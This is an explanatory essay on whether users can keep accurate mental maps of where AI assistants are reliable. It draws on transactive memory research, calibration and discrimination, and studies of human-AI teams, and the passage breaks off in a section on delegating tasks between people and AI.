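# Can people keep accurate mental maps of where an AI assistant is reliable?

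## What a mental map of AI reliability is, and the memory research behind it

AI assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are programs that answer questions and carry out tasks on almost any subject. They do some kinds of task far more reliably than others, and a wrong answer often reads as smoothly as a right one. Users therefore have to keep deciding whether to accept an answer or check it.

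Suppose a bakery owner asks an assistant to reword a stiff letter to a supplier, and then asks how much she can sell in a year before she has to register for sales tax. She sends the letter after one reading because she can see that it is better. She can't judge the tax figure that way because she doesn't know the right answer. Looking it up would take a quarter of an hour, but a mistake could mean a fine. Whether she checks the figure depends largely on what she already believes about the assistant, perhaps that it is good with letters but shaky on local tax rules. A user's *reliability map* is their set of beliefs about how likely an AI assistant is to be right on each kind of task.

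The baker's map may be accurate or badly off, and she may have little idea where it came from. Whether people can keep an accurate map of an AI's reliability is a fairly new question, but psychologists have studied a closely related one for forty years, in couples and work teams whose members come to rely on what the others know.

### How a couple remembers more than either partner

A *transactive memory system* is a way in which people who work together divide up knowledge and keep track of who holds which part. The social psychologist Daniel Wegner described transactive memory in a 1985 chapter with Giuliano and Hertel and in a 1987 chapter of his own. He wanted to keep part of an older idea. Many social theorists of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries had written as though groups had minds of their own, and later psychologists had mostly given up the idea. In Wegner's account,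 people who live or work together have separate memories and link them by talking to each other, so there is no need to suppose a separate group mind.

Wegner, Erber and Raymond (1991), in *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships*, give the example of a blackout in which one partner has no idea where the candles are but can still find them by asking the other. Each partner only has to remember his or her own share of what is in the house, plus roughly what the other's share covers.

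Wegner described this with the three stages that psychologists use for a single person's memory. Take a plumber who shows a couple how to restart their boiler. The husband usually deals with the house, so he listens closely and his wife lets the details go; that is encoding, when new information comes in and ends up with one person rather than another. Storage is what follows. He keeps the procedure, and she keeps only a label, something like "boiler: ask him". When the heating fails in January she uses the label and asks, which is retrieval. If his instructions work, the label gets stronger. If the radiators stay cold, she has reason to revise it. (She finds out quickly with a boiler. With plenty of other questions she might never find out.)

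Her labels make up her *expertise directory*, which is the term for a person's beliefs about who knows what. Wegner and colleagues borrowed the word "directory" from computing. Computers with separate memories can share what they hold if each one stores a directory, a short record of what is on the others. The more out of date these records are, the worse the sharing works. In *A Computer Network Model of Human Transactive Memory* (1995), Wegner extended the comparison and named three jobs for any group of people who share memory this way. They must learn who knows what, get new items to the right person, and use what they know about one another to plan their searches.

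The first entries come from stereotypes. People guess what a stranger knows from age, sex and the like, and Wegner and colleagues call these guesses "default settings". Better entries come later. Partners may agree on one, as when one of them takes over the bills and becomes the person to ask about money. They also infer expertise from what they learn of each other's tastes and history (someone who loves the zoo probably knows a bit about animals), or from their own ignorance, since almost anyone may know more about a subject than someone who knows nothing about it. And they notice who had access to the information, such as who took the call about Saturday's party, or who talked to the host longest or most recently.

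To test whether couples have such an arrangement, Wegner and colleagues recruited 59 dating couples who had been together for at least three months. They tested some couples together and split up the others for the experiment, pairing each person with a stranger of the opposite sex. Every pair silently studied 64 sentences on cards and tried to remember an underlined item in each. The items came from seven categories, including food, history, alcohol and television. Afterwards, each person worked alone to write down what they could recall, and an item counted for the pair if either partner recalled it.

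When pairs received no instructions on how to divide the task, real couples recalled 31.4 items on average and strangers 27.6. That gap is modest, and Wegner and colleagues admit that the result is "not particularly robust". The comparison was more telling when the experimenters told each pair who should remember which categories. Strangers then recalled 30.1 items, while couples fell to 23.8. This suggests that the couples already had their own way of dividing up what to remember, and that the assigned plan disrupted it. Couples may instead have disliked being assigned categories more than strangers did, but the size of the drop makes the first explanation more plausible.

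In the same experiment, partners in real couples filled in a questionnaire about who knew more in each of the seven categories, and they agreed on 5.5 of them on average. Strangers, who had to compare themselves with a typical person of the opposite sex, agreed on 4.0, and guessing would give 3.5. So couples share a directory of who knows what, but it can be wrong, as when both partners mistakenly believe that he is the one who knows history. Brandon and Hollingshead (2004), in *Transactive Memory Systems in Organizations*, treat the accuracy of such beliefs and the sharing of them as separate properties of a group. Even an accurate directory can go out of date. In some experiments, teams that had swapped a member kept working by the old division of labor.

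### What researchers measure when they measure it

Researchers can rarely hand a workplace team a stack of cards, so they mostly use questionnaires. *Measuring transactive memory systems in the field* (Lewis, 2003) introduced the standard one, in which team members agree or disagree with 15 statements about specialization, credibility and coordination. Lewis tried it on 124 laboratory teams, 64 teams of business students doing consulting work, and 27 teams from technology companies.

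*Measuring Transactive Memory Systems Using Network Analysis* (King, 2017) illustrates the three with a family that decorates the house for a holiday every year. Anne keeps track of the date, Ben stores the decorations and Christine hangs them.

- *Specialization* means that members know different things. Only Ben can say which box the lights are in.
- *Credibility* is the belief that a partner's knowledge can be relied on, whether or not it can. When Anne says the holiday is next week, Ben fetches the boxes without looking at a calendar.
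- *Coordination* means that the members work together smoothly. Ben passes the boxes to Christine, and nobody has to discuss whose turn it is on the ladder.

Lewis and Herndon (2011), in *Transactive Memory Systems*, say that a transactive memory system consists of the members' knowledge, including how it is divided among them, and the processes by which they learn, store and retrieve it. Researchers often treat specialization, credibility and coordination as the system's parts, but Lewis and Herndon say these are signs that the system is at work, and only when all three appear together. A team with a strict schedule or a firm chain of command may score very high on coordination without having a transactive memory system.

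Credibility needs the same caution, because a high score shows that people trust what their partners know, not that they are right to. *Transactive memory systems scale for couples* (2015) adapts Lewis's questionnaire, and 397 people in relationships completed it. One item reads, "When my partner provides information, I want to double-check it for myself." It is reverse-scored, so wanting to check lowers the credibility score. That seems reasonable for partners who have been together for some years, but odd for the baker and her tax figure, since her wish to check may be the most accurate thing on her map.

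People who work with AI assistants do seem to combine trust and checking in this way. In *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little*, Meske, Hermanns and Brachten (2026) interviewed 14 knowledge workers, most of whom used an assistant daily or almost daily. They were happy to let it polish text whose content they had already vetted, but they had doubts when it supplied facts that were new to them. One called it "very reliable at spreading fake news". They kept using the assistant and checked its work, although transactive memory theory, as Meske and colleagues read it, would predict that people drop a partner like that. Meske and colleagues suggest that the entries in people's mental directories carry "trust markers", which prompt them to verify some kinds of answer and accept others. A reliability map is much the same idea, but it also includes how likely each kind of answer is to be right. The interviews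 can show that people hold such entries, but not whether the entries are correct, because nobody compared them with how often the assistant was right.

The interviewees also said that they had a picture of what the assistant could do, while the assistant had little or no information about them and lost what it had when they opened a new chat. A person and an assistant may therefore not form a transactive memory system in the full sense. Lewis and Herndon also object to calling a group a transactive memory system merely because its members know who knows what. The question about mental maps doesn't depend on whether the term applies, because it concerns only whether the entry for the assistant in a person's directory is accurate.

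### From partners to search engines

Wegner helped extend the theory from people to machines. In 2011, he, Sparrow and Liu published four experiments in *Science* on what they named the Google effect, the tendency to forget information that is easy to find online. In one experiment, people answered trivia questions and then named the colors in which words appeared on a screen. They were slower with computer-related words, especially after hard questions, and the researchers took this as a sign that not knowing an answer had made people think of computers. In others, people typed trivia statements into a computer. They remembered the statements less well if they expected to be able to look them up later, and they were better at remembering where a statement had been saved than what it said. The researchers concluded that people treat the internet somewhat like a knowledgeable spouse. "We're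 just remembering a different range of things," Wegner says in Bloom's article for *Harvard Magazine*, *Daniel Wegner finds that access to information online changes memory function*.

Later attempts to replicate this study have had mixed results. In 2018, Camerer and colleagues repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, including the study's color-naming task, which failed to replicate. A 2020 attempt that followed the original team's advice on method found no conclusive evidence for the effect either. The finding about saved information has held up better. Schooler and Storm reproduced it, but only among people who had already seen that saved material would still be there when they wanted it. A 2024 meta-analysis of 35 studies by Gong and Yang found that frequent searching is associated with changes in how people process and remember information.

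Some critics reject the comparison with couples because they see a search engine as a tool for looking things up, with no exchange between it and the user. They may well be right about search engines, but this is less obviously true of a program that holds a conversation. Schooler and Storm's finding is more useful here than the dispute over terms. They found that people relied on a computer to remember things once experience had taught them that it was dependable. Dependability was easy to judge in that case because a file is either there or it isn't. An assistant nearly always produces an answer, so users can infer very little about whether the answer is correct from the fact that they received one.

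### What an accurate map has to contain

Users need to know more than how often an assistant is right to judge how far to trust it, as a small calculation shows.

Suppose an assistant handles 100 tasks for someone. Eighty are routine, and it gets 95% of those right, which is 76. The other 20 are unusual, and it gets half of those right, which is 10. Overall, it gets 86 of the 100 tasks right.

Suppose a user, Marta, expects the assistant to be right 86% of the time on every task. That matches its overall accuracy, but her mental map, if she has one, shows no differences between tasks. She trusts the assistant 9 points too little on routine tasks and 36 points too much on unusual ones. Another user, Paul, correctly expects it to be right 95% of the time on routine tasks and 50% on unusual ones.

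Marta and Paul are equally well calibrated, but Paul discriminates better. *Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. Marta is well calibrated because she has 86% confidence in every answer and 86% of them are correct. *Discrimination* is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and Marta has none, since she gives every answer the same number. A common way to measure it is to draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random and see how often the right one gets the higher confidence, with ties settled by a coin toss. Marta scores 50%, which is chance, and Paul scores about 80%. If each had time to check only 20 answers, Paul would check the unusual tasks and find 10 of the 14 errors, while Marta would have to pick at random and would find about 3.

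A person can also have discrimination without calibration. Ines expects the assistant to be right on 70% of routine tasks and 25% of unusual ones. Both estimates are 25 points too low, but she ranks the tasks in the same order as Paul and would check the same 20 answers.

Even with his map, Paul is as confident in the four wrong routine answers as in the 76 right ones, because his beliefs are about kinds of task, not single answers. To catch those four, he would have to notice a problem in the answers themselves. That takes knowledge of the subject and *metacognition*, which is judging one's own knowledge and performance. The baker could safely use the assistant for her letter partly because she could tell a good letter from a bad one and knew that she could. If she wrongly believes she would spot an incorrect tax threshold, she may be misled even if her view of the assistant is sound.

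A user who misjudges an assistant's reliability can err in two ways. *Overreliance* is accepting its wrong answers, and *underreliance* is rejecting its right answers or not seeking them. The same user can be prone to both. Marta risks overreliance on the unusual tasks and underreliance on the routine ones, so telling her to trust the assistant more, or less, would reduce one error but worsen the other. *Oversight* is a person's checking, correcting or refusing of what an AI system produces, and Marta's misjudgments will lead her to use some of it on answers that don't need it.

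### Three views of whether people can draw the map

One view is that users can learn an assistant's strengths and weaknesses much as they learn a colleague's, by working with it and noticing how its answers turn out.

People also systematically misjudge where AI is reliable. AI competence is *jagged*, meaning that AI can get very different results on tasks that look alike, or equally hard, to people. People go wrong through *human projection*, which is expecting AI to find the same tasks hard or easy that people do.

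The remaining view is that the assistant, or the software and institutions around it, should tell people where its answers are reliable rather than rely on users' memory at all.

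## How human groups learn who knows what, and how they get it wrong

Users might learn an assistant's strengths the way they learn a colleague's. People can generally learn what their colleagues are good at, and psychologists have a fairly good idea of how they do it. But groups also form wrong beliefs about their members, and they can hold these as firmly as the right ones.

### The radio experiments

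Much of the evidence goes back to an experiment reported in *Group Versus Individual Training and Group Performance* (Liang, Moreland and Argote, 1995). People learned to assemble a radio, some in groups and others alone. A week later, everyone worked in same-gender groups of three. Those who had trained in a group kept the same partners, while those who had trained alone were put in new groups. Each group tried to recall the assembly procedure and then built a radio.

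The groups that had trained together recalled more and built better radios. Liang and colleagues analyzed videotapes of the groups to find out why. In this line of research, judges rate the tapes for specialization, coordination and credibility, the three signs that Lewis's questionnaire later covered. The analysis indicated that training together had helped mainly by giving the groups a transactive memory system.

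Getting to know and like each other is evidently not enough to explain why groups that train together build better radios. In a follow-up, Moreland and colleagues gave a team-building exercise before the test to some groups whose members had trained separately. These groups still did worse than the ones that had trained together.

Prichard and Ashleigh (2007), in *The effects of team-skills training on transactive memory and performance*, report a result that seems to contradict this. They gave general teamwork training to some of their 16 three-person teams, and the trained teams scored higher than the rest on both transactive memory and performance. But the training included setting goals and assigning roles, so it probably got people talking about who should do what, which a team-building exercise doesn't necessarily do. The sample was also small.

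In 2000, Moreland and Myaskovsky left out the shared training. Before the task began, they gave group members a ranking of one another's skills at its various parts. The members had not talked to each other beforehand, yet the ranking improved both their transactive memory scores and their performance. So people can learn who knows what from someone who already has the right information, as well as from experience.

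### Watching, talking and guessing

People usually have to work out their partners' strengths from results. *Task Allocation in Teams as a Multi-Armed Bandit* (Marjieh, Gokhale and colleagues, 2024) studied how well they do this. Each participant had two teammates, both simple bots, and repeatedly decided who should do each of three kinds of task: identifying a blurry image, detecting a voice command in noise and solving an anagram. The participant's goal was to get the best result for the team.

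Finding out what a teammate can do uses up tasks that a proven teammate might have done better. Mathematicians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. One well-known solution, Upper Confidence Bound, rates each teammate by the best ability that the evidence still allows. Suppose one has solved six anagrams out of ten and another has solved one out of two. The first has the better record, but two attempts are little evidence, so the method assigns the next anagram to the second. Marjieh and colleagues compared people with this method and another standard one, and in some cases people did about as well.

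People who don't keep testing their judgments of others can get stuck with wrong ones. If Nadia decides after one bad week that Tom is hopeless with spreadsheets and takes hers to somebody else from then on, she will never see him get one right. If she had overrated him instead, she would have kept giving him spreadsheets, and his mistakes would have turned up in her own work. Experience therefore tends to correct overrating better than underrating, at least where mistakes are easy to see.

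People learn who knows what more quickly by talking than by watching. In *Communication in Transactive Memory Systems*, Yan, Hollingshead and colleagues (2021) reviewed 64 studies and concluded that groups form these systems by communicating about expertise. Once a system exists, members talk more about where to send new information and how to get it back. Yan and colleagues add that direct conversation isn't strictly necessary, which fits the experiment with the ranking.

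Some kinds of talk help more than others. Lewis and Herndon describe laboratory research by Pearsall and colleagues that linked the growth of a transactive memory system to members asking about each other's roles and explaining their own. Formal roles can also help, since newcomers can use job titles to work out whom to ask. They help most when group members don't yet know who knows what. In the memory experiment by Wegner and colleagues, assigning categories improved recall a little for pairs of strangers but made it considerably worse for real couples.

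Before any of this has happened, people guess who knows what. Hollingshead and Fraidin (2003), also reviewed by Lewis and Herndon, found that people used gender stereotypes to infer what a partner knew, and that these guesses affected how the pair divided responsibilities. A wrong guess can come true. If a couple assumes that he knows more about cars, he will be the one who listens when the mechanic explains the noise, and in a year or two he really will know more. By then the guess is accurate, but she might have been the better choice.

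### Believing it and being right

A group can therefore all accept a directory that is inaccurate. In *Transactive Memory Systems in Organizations* (2004), Brandon and Hollingshead treat the basic entry as a link between a task, the expertise it needs and a person, which helps show where errors get in. Someone in an office might believe that fixing the printer takes knowledge of networks and that Priya has it. He may overestimate how much she knows, or he may be right about her but wrong about the task, because the printer is only out of toner.

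Besides accuracy and sharedness, Brandon and Hollingshead include validation, the degree to which members take part in the system. For example, a team can correctly agree that Priya is the network expert but still take network questions to whoever sits nearest.

People can know a great deal about a subject without their colleagues realizing it or consulting them. A 2005 study by Palazzolo, reviewed in *Network Analysis in Communication Research* (2026), surveyed 154 members of 12 existing teams. Members rated their own expertise and each other's, and named the people they would consult on particular topics. They tended to choose people they saw as experts, but a person's self-rating only weakly predicted whether others would consult them. Either judgment could be mistaken, because neither self-ratings nor colleagues' ratings test actual knowledge.

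It is harder to establish whether accurate beliefs about who knows what improve a group's performance. Austin (2003), in *Transactive memory in organizational groups*, studied mature groups, whereas most earlier studies had used laboratory groups or groups with a single project. He combined four things in one measure: how much the members knew, how specialized they were, how far they agreed about who knew what, and how accurate those beliefs were. Groups that scored higher came closer to their goals and got better evaluations, both from outsiders and from their own members. The same held for knowledge of who in the group had useful relationships with people outside it. This is good evidence that knowing who knows what matters in real workplaces, but the main result is for all four components together, and a group with knowledgeable members would probably do well even with a mediocre sense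 of who knew what.

*Transactive memory systems in context* (Bachrach, Lewis and colleagues, 2019) pooled 76 studies with 6,869 sampling units and found that the strength of the link between transactive memory and team performance varies with national culture. The link is stronger where people more readily accept unequal power and where loyalty to one's own group counts for more. *Conditioning team cognition* (Niler and colleagues, 2021) combined 107 studies of team cognition, a wider category that includes transactive memory. The average correlation with performance was 0.35, and it ranged from 0.22 to 0.42 depending on the kind of team. With a correlation of 0.35, about 61% of the teams in the better half for cognition would also be in the better half for performance, compared with 50% by chance. The other 39% would be in the worse half for performance despite their better cognition.

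In their meta-analysis, Bachrach and colleagues found that teams with more diverse information, or a more even mix of men and women, tended to have weaker transactive memory systems. In another, Niler and colleagues found the highest correlation, 0.42, in teams whose members came from different social categories. Mixed teams may find it harder to build a directory of who knows what and gain more from having one, though the two analyses measured different things.

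These are correlations, and repeated success may lead a team to think highly of its members. The questionnaires also mostly measure beliefs. Somewhat reassuringly, Zhou and Pazos (2020) found in another meta-analysis, *Empirical perspectives of transactive memory systems*, that how researchers measured transactive memory made no difference to its link with team outcomes. The radio experiments are still better evidence of cause and effect because the researchers decided who trained together.

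### How directories go wrong

People often mistake status for expertise. Bunderson (2003), in *Recognizing and utilizing expertise in work groups*, studied self-managed production teams in a large American high-technology firm. He examined whether task-related cues, such as experience and education, or social cues, such as gender and ethnicity, predicted whom members considered expert. Social cues were stronger predictors in new teams and in teams where a few people made the decisions than in other teams. Members of older and more democratic teams relied more on task-related cues. Teams also performed better when the members with the relevant background had the most influence.

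One of Bunderson's findings explains why group members have trouble noticing this error. *Work groups perform best when expertise is judged from task-relevant cues* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2004) reports that he found no sign of social cues affecting influence except through perceived expertise. In other words, team members deferred to a high-status colleague because they thought the colleague was better at the job.

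Barton and Bunderson (2014), in *Assessing member expertise in groups*, attribute such mistakes to the rules of thumb people use to judge each other's expertise, which are efficient and usually the best method available. A false impression can also keep the real expert quiet, which makes it hard for the group to correct its mistake. Kellogg Insight's *When What You Know Is Not Enough* describes work by Phillips and Thomas-Hunt, who found that expectations about gender interfere with how people express their expertise and with how others see and use it.

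Even an accurate understanding of who knows what becomes outdated when the group changes. In a 2007 study by Lewis and colleagues, some groups working on an assembly task developed a transactive memory system and then had one member replaced. These groups tended to keep using the old system, which hurt their performance. Lewis and Herndon attribute the problem less to gaps in the groups' knowledge than to how they shared and retrieved it. Members presumably kept directing questions according to the old division of knowledge.

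When the researchers coached such groups to pause and reflect on what their members knew, the problem disappeared, and these groups did better than groups whose membership had never changed. That advantage suggests that people in stable groups also have outdated beliefs about who knows what, but no newcomer to prompt them to check.

A group can also lack knowledge because everyone assumes that someone else has it. In a small theater company whose fire certificate expires in March, the director might think the stage manager handles it, while the stage manager thinks the bookkeeper does because there is a fee to pay, and the bookkeeper has never heard of it. The director and the stage manager each think they know who is responsible, so neither checks, though a two-minute conversation would reveal the gap.

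This problem is easy to recognize but has attracted little direct research. *Illusion of Understanding in Transactive Memory Systems* studies a related one. Its title refers to people's tendency to overestimate how well they can explain how everyday things work. In an online experiment, 23 pairs of people who had chosen each other as partners rated their own knowledge of bicycles, their partner's and the pair's combined knowledge, before and after tasks that included drawing a bicycle. Before the tasks, people rated their own knowledge at 4.74 out of 7 on average. Overrated knowledge is a slightly different problem from knowledge that nobody has, but it can lead to it, since a pair who overrate their combined knowledge will see no reason to ask anyone else.

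Finally, people may stop using a directory once it is out of date. Sundaresan (2026), in *Hivemind*, writes that as workloads rise in organizations, people stop updating the directory and then quietly abandon it once it is stale. He thinks the burden of updating is the main reason transactive memory has not spread beyond small, stable teams. This account is plausible, but it rests on an earlier paper by Peltokorpi, not on new data. Sundaresan is also proposing a system that would relieve people of this work.

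Software can do some of the upkeep. Sundaresan mentions expert-finding systems, which use traces such as email records and document authorship to infer who is likely to know about a subject. Workers often resist this technology, however, because they would rather ask a person. People can also abandon their own mental directories, though less easily than they abandon a page on the company's intranet. Someone who has been sent to the wrong colleague three times may stop looking for the right one and ask a friend or guess instead.

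### When directories work

Four conditions seem to make the difference between groups that get this right and groups that don't. The list is an inference from separate studies, and some of it has better support than the rest. (An AI assistant might meet some of the conditions and fail others.)

*Stable partners* have the most supporting evidence. Learning what a colleague can do takes time, and the knowledge is useful only if the colleague stays. Bunderson's longer-lived teams used better cues to judge expertise, and the groups in the 2007 assembly experiment had trouble when one member changed. Huckman, Staats and Upton studied 1,015 software project teams at Wipro, an Indian company. Drawing on their work, strategy+business' *Studying the Performance of Fluid Teams* recommends building teams from people who have worked together before.

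The partner's abilities also have to be reasonably stable. *When AI Joins the Team!* (2026), a paper on software developers, points out that technology can change faster than a team can track who knows what. A colleague who knew the old payroll system well may be a beginner on the new one, and her coworkers will still think of her as the expert for some months.

Experience can correct a group's beliefs about who knows what only when there are *visible errors*. Partners who assemble a radio together can see who hesitates over a part and whether the finished radio is badly built. In much office work, mistakes are harder to see. Suppose a colleague gets 3 answers in 10 wrong, but his team finds out about only one of the three. He will seem to be right 90% of the time, though the true figure is 70%. Working with him for longer will only make the team surer of the 90%. They need a better way to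 discover mistakes, such as checking a few of his answers at random.

It also matters that partners say when a question is outside their field. Pearsall, Ellis and Bell (2008), in *Slippage in the System*, tested what happens when team members give a false picture of what they know. The study had 276 students, in 69 teams of four, defend a region in a computer simulation. Each member controlled different vehicles and knew about different kinds of intruder, so the team depended on everyone knowing who had which vehicles and knowledge. The researchers counted three kinds of error: misstating one's own expertise, passing information to someone who couldn't use it, and asking the wrong person.

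Only misstatements were associated with worse team performance (a correlation of −0.37). They were also associated with members having a less accurate picture of each other's roles (−0.43). Passing information to the wrong teammate had almost no relationship with performance (−0.05), and people asked the wrong teammate too rarely for the researchers to analyze it. Misstatements probably matter more because a false claim about oneself misleads three teammates and affects whatever they do next, while a misdirected message is a single mistake. Consistent with this, misstatements accounted for 14% of the variation in performance, but only 3% once Pearsall and colleagues allowed for the accuracy of members' picture of each other's roles. However, the researchers didn't induce the errors, so weaker teams may have made more of them. Pearsall and colleagues also note that when members accept a false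 claim, their mental models can end up very similar and very inaccurate.

Honesty of this kind depends partly on motive. Jarvenpaa and Majchrzak, whom Lewis and Herndon cite, argue that experts whose goals conflict may not share what they know. A consultant paid by the hour also has some reason not to say "ask someone else". Bluffing is usually riskier between colleagues who will meet again, because being found out damages a reputation they still need.

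The remaining condition is that *skills cluster in familiar ways*, so that people can infer what they haven't seen. Colleagues who have seen a new accountant handle a difficult tax return assume, without testing her, that she can handle simple ones. They base this on long experience of other people and themselves, and they are nearly always right. The task-relevant cues in Bunderson's study also depend on clustering, since a degree or ten years in a trade is informative only if the skills that go with it tend to occur together. Researchers on transactive memory have mostly taken this for granted, which is reasonable as long as all the partners are human. If skills didn't cluster, a directory would need a separate entry for every task, and each success or failure would improve only one entry.

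## The view that users learn an assistant's strengths as they learn a colleague's

People who hold this view think users learn an assistant's strengths by working with it. Users give it some work, see how it turns out, and change what they give it next, as they would with a new colleague. They may even learn faster, since someone who asks three questions a day sees about a thousand answers in a year, and few colleagues provide that much evidence.

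### How a program joins the team

Hopf, Nahr and colleagues (2025), in *The group mind of hybrid teams with humans and intelligent agents*, give a detailed version of the argument. They studied two health-coaching chatbots that run on the MobileCoach platform. MAX helped asthma patients aged 10 to 15, along with a family member and health professionals. PEACH offered ten weeks of coaching to people who wanted to change a personality trait, for instance to become more outgoing. The researchers coded 483 pages of interviews, user feedback and project documents.

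They argue that people either use a program like this as a store, like a notebook or a shared folder, or include it in the team's transactive memory and leave some of the knowledge work to it. How people treat it depends on how hard the task is and how well the program handles it. If it does the task at least as well as a person would, people rely on it as they would on a knowledgeable teammate.

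The same people can treat the same program in both ways. The health professionals who worked with MAX rated videos of children using their inhalers themselves, because the software couldn't do that well, and used MAX only to store the ratings. But they were glad to let it turn the ratings into written feedback. They had a small mental map of MAX's reliability that distinguished between two tasks in the same job. People could also lower their opinion of a program. When a chatbot offered only a few fixed replies to choose from, users came to treat it as little more than a place to store information.

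Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI teaming*, observed how people work with a machine they already know well. They put 180 intensive-care doctors and nurses into 45 teams of four, and each team had to diagnose and treat a simulated patient in a life-threatening condition. The "AI agent" was a ventilator that automatically adjusts a patient's breathing support based on continuous measurements. Everyone had worked with it for at least six months, and for almost three years on average. The researchers coded 9,850 events from the recordings and analyzed which kinds of behavior tended to directly follow others.

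In the better-performing half of the teams, when someone looked at the ventilator's data, the next step tended to be a new idea about the diagnosis or a doubt about what the team was doing. Both links were weaker in the other half. The better teams didn't consult the ventilator any more often, so they seem to have made better use of its data when they did. People who know what information a machine can provide would behave like this. *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming* makes the related point that the information in an AI system may never come to light if clinicians don't know to ask for it.

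However, the better teams may have been better at medicine, and so have made better use of any reading. Bienefeld and colleagues also found that right after someone asked a human teammate for information, new ideas and doubts came up less often than chance would predict. They suggest that people may feel more comfortable raising doubts when the information comes from a machine. The pattern may also arise because a question to a colleague is usually followed by an answer, which leaves less room for anything else. A ventilator also differs greatly from a general assistant, because it does one job and its users can compare its readings with the patient in front of them.

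### How users sort an assistant's work

The 14 knowledge workers whom Meske and colleagues interviewed were in a situation closer to the baker's. They trusted an assistant more with wording than with facts, and they matched their checks to the task. One pasted the assistant's wording into her reports and then checked the phrasing again, because it could be clumsy and still contained mistakes. Another ran its code in a spreadsheet and, when it failed, gave the assistant the error message. A third said he had learned from experience that it sometimes makes things up, so he couldn't use its output at work without checking it.

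By their own account, some users judge an assistant more carefully than they judge people, including their boss. One interviewee said that if her supervisor says something, "then it must be that way", because he is much smarter than she is.

For *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?*, Akgun and Toker (2026) surveyed a much larger group, 645 college students in the United States and 246 in Türkiye. They asked the students how practiced they were with AI tools, whether they divided work and coordinated with the tool, and whether they reworked its output. They also asked whether the students had thought critically while using it for an academic task, for example by assessing how reliable its output was.

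Experience had no direct link with critical thinking in the study's statistical model. More experienced students were more likely to report critical thinking only to the extent that they also divided work with the tool or reworked what it produced, and dividing work accounted for more than two-thirds of this indirect link. The pattern was much the same in both countries, although the link between experience and dividing work was stronger in the United States. This fits the comparison with colleagues quite well, since someone can sit next to a colleague for a year and learn little about her strengths if they never share work.

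The links are weak, though. The correlation between dividing work and critical thinking was 0.17, so one accounts for about 3% of the variation in the other. Akgun and Toker surveyed the students only once, so thoughtful students may just be more likely to divide up the work. Their measure of critical thinking was also crude. Students answered yes or no, then had to back up their answer by choosing at least one tactic from a list or describing their own. Students who checked one reference out of twenty would answer yes, as would those who checked them all.

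### What a credibility score leaves out

None of these studies compared what people believed about a program with how often it was right. Bienefeld and colleagues measured how well each team treated its patient, but not whether its members had an accurate idea of what the ventilator could do.

The omission matters most for Hopf and colleagues because their argument depends on how well the program has mastered a task, while users can respond only to how capable it seems to them. As evidence that MAX had mastered conversation, Hopf and colleagues report that 15,078 of 15,152 conversational turns were between patients and the chatbot, and only 74 were between patients and health professionals. These counts don't measure the quality of the chatbot's advice. Nearly 70% of the words in the interview material also came from interviews with researchers on the project, who may have had a higher opinion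 of the chatbots than users did.

Hopf and colleagues report other sources of trust. Health professionals had to introduce MAX to families at the start, and one doctor said it would otherwise be "like a black box". An age-appropriate cartoon character also helped build trust. A doctor's recommendation may be good evidence that a program works, but a cartoon character's friendliness is not evidence that its advice is right.

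The team behind MAX also worked on software that counts a patient's coughs at night. Suppose it misses a third of a child's coughs. The child is asleep, the parents are in another room, and the doctor sees only the total in the morning, so they might trust the count for years without seeing a reason to doubt it. Hopf and colleagues found that team members did not want to look inside such models, because they cared about the results. Judging a model by its results is usually sensible, but here nobody would notice that the results were wrong.

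A credibility score has the same limitation. One person may rate an assistant highly because she has checked 50 of its answers and found 49 of them right, while another gives the same rating because the answers are well written, without having checked any. In Akgun and Toker's data, credibility ratings had almost no correlation with critical thinking (0.03). Students who found the tool credible were about as likely as the others to say they had evaluated its output.

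McWilliams and Randolph (2024), in *Transactive memory systems in superteams*, surveyed members of virtual teams that used an intelligent assistant. Stronger transactive memory was associated with more trust in the assistant, which was associated with more knowledge sharing. The survey didn't measure how far the assistant deserved that trust, so we can't tell whether the added trust was a good thing. *Fostering Collective Intelligence in Human–AI Collaboration* argues for including AI in a team's transactive memory but warns that people might come to trust AI teammates too much.

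There is reasonable evidence that people form a mental map of what an assistant can do and that the map affects how they work. To test its accuracy, researchers have to ask people to predict where an assistant will succeed and compare the predictions with the results, as some experiments have done.

### What the assistant remembers about the user

The comparison with colleagues also assumes that both sides contribute. People learn who knows what largely by talking about it, and a good colleague may say "you know more about this than I do". Meske and colleagues' interviewees described a more one-sided relationship, in which they started every exchange and decided what to accept, and one compared it to a boss's relationship with an employee. They missed the follow-up questions and disagreements they got from people.

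Their complaint that an assistant loses its information about them with every new chat is no longer generally true of the best-known assistants. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Tries to Win Users From ChatGPT With Memory Feature* (2026) reports that Claude gained memory across conversations for free users in March, and that ChatGPT's free plan already had it. In June, OpenAI began rolling out a new memory system for ChatGPT, which lets conversations start "from shared context rather than from scratch".

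Not everyone has this kind of memory at work. According to Anthropic, Claude's memory is on by default for individual plans, but owners of team and enterprise plans decide whether it is available. In most organizations that joined before the end of October 2026, members also have to turn it on themselves. Assistants' memory also makes mistakes. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* cites OpenAI's own figures showing that factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, which still leaves about one fact in six not recalled correctly.

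Memory makes an assistant more like a colleague, but it doesn't help users much in learning where the assistant is reliable. OpenAI describes it as a way for ChatGPT to learn a user's preferences, projects and constraints. If the assistant has a record of where the baker's shop is, it may give her the right country's tax threshold without her asking. She still can't tell from the answer whether the figure is correct. Memory could also make it harder to learn from other people's experience, because she and a friend may get different answers to the same question.

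A colleague also tends to hear when her advice goes wrong, and may be more careful the next time. An assistant has no record of the baker's fine unless the baker mentions it. Rubin (2025), in *Teamwork makes the dream work*, writes that it is "not evident" that teams of people and AI can develop transactive memory as human teams do. This one-sidedness is a good reason to doubt that they can, but the baker can still have an accurate map of the assistant's reliability because she keeps that map herself.

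### Knowing when to hand work over

Even an accurate map is of limited use to someone who misjudges her own abilities. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, studied how people and an AI system delegate work to each other. Their working paper, *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (2019), sets out three conditions that have to hold if the two are to do better together than the better of them would do alone:

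- *Complementary skills.* Each can do some tasks that the other can't.
- *Recognition.* Whoever hands out the work can tell which tasks these are.
- *Efficient delegation.* Each task then goes to the one who is better at it.

A person can try to meet the last two conditions by doing the task herself when she is certain of the answer and delegating it otherwise.

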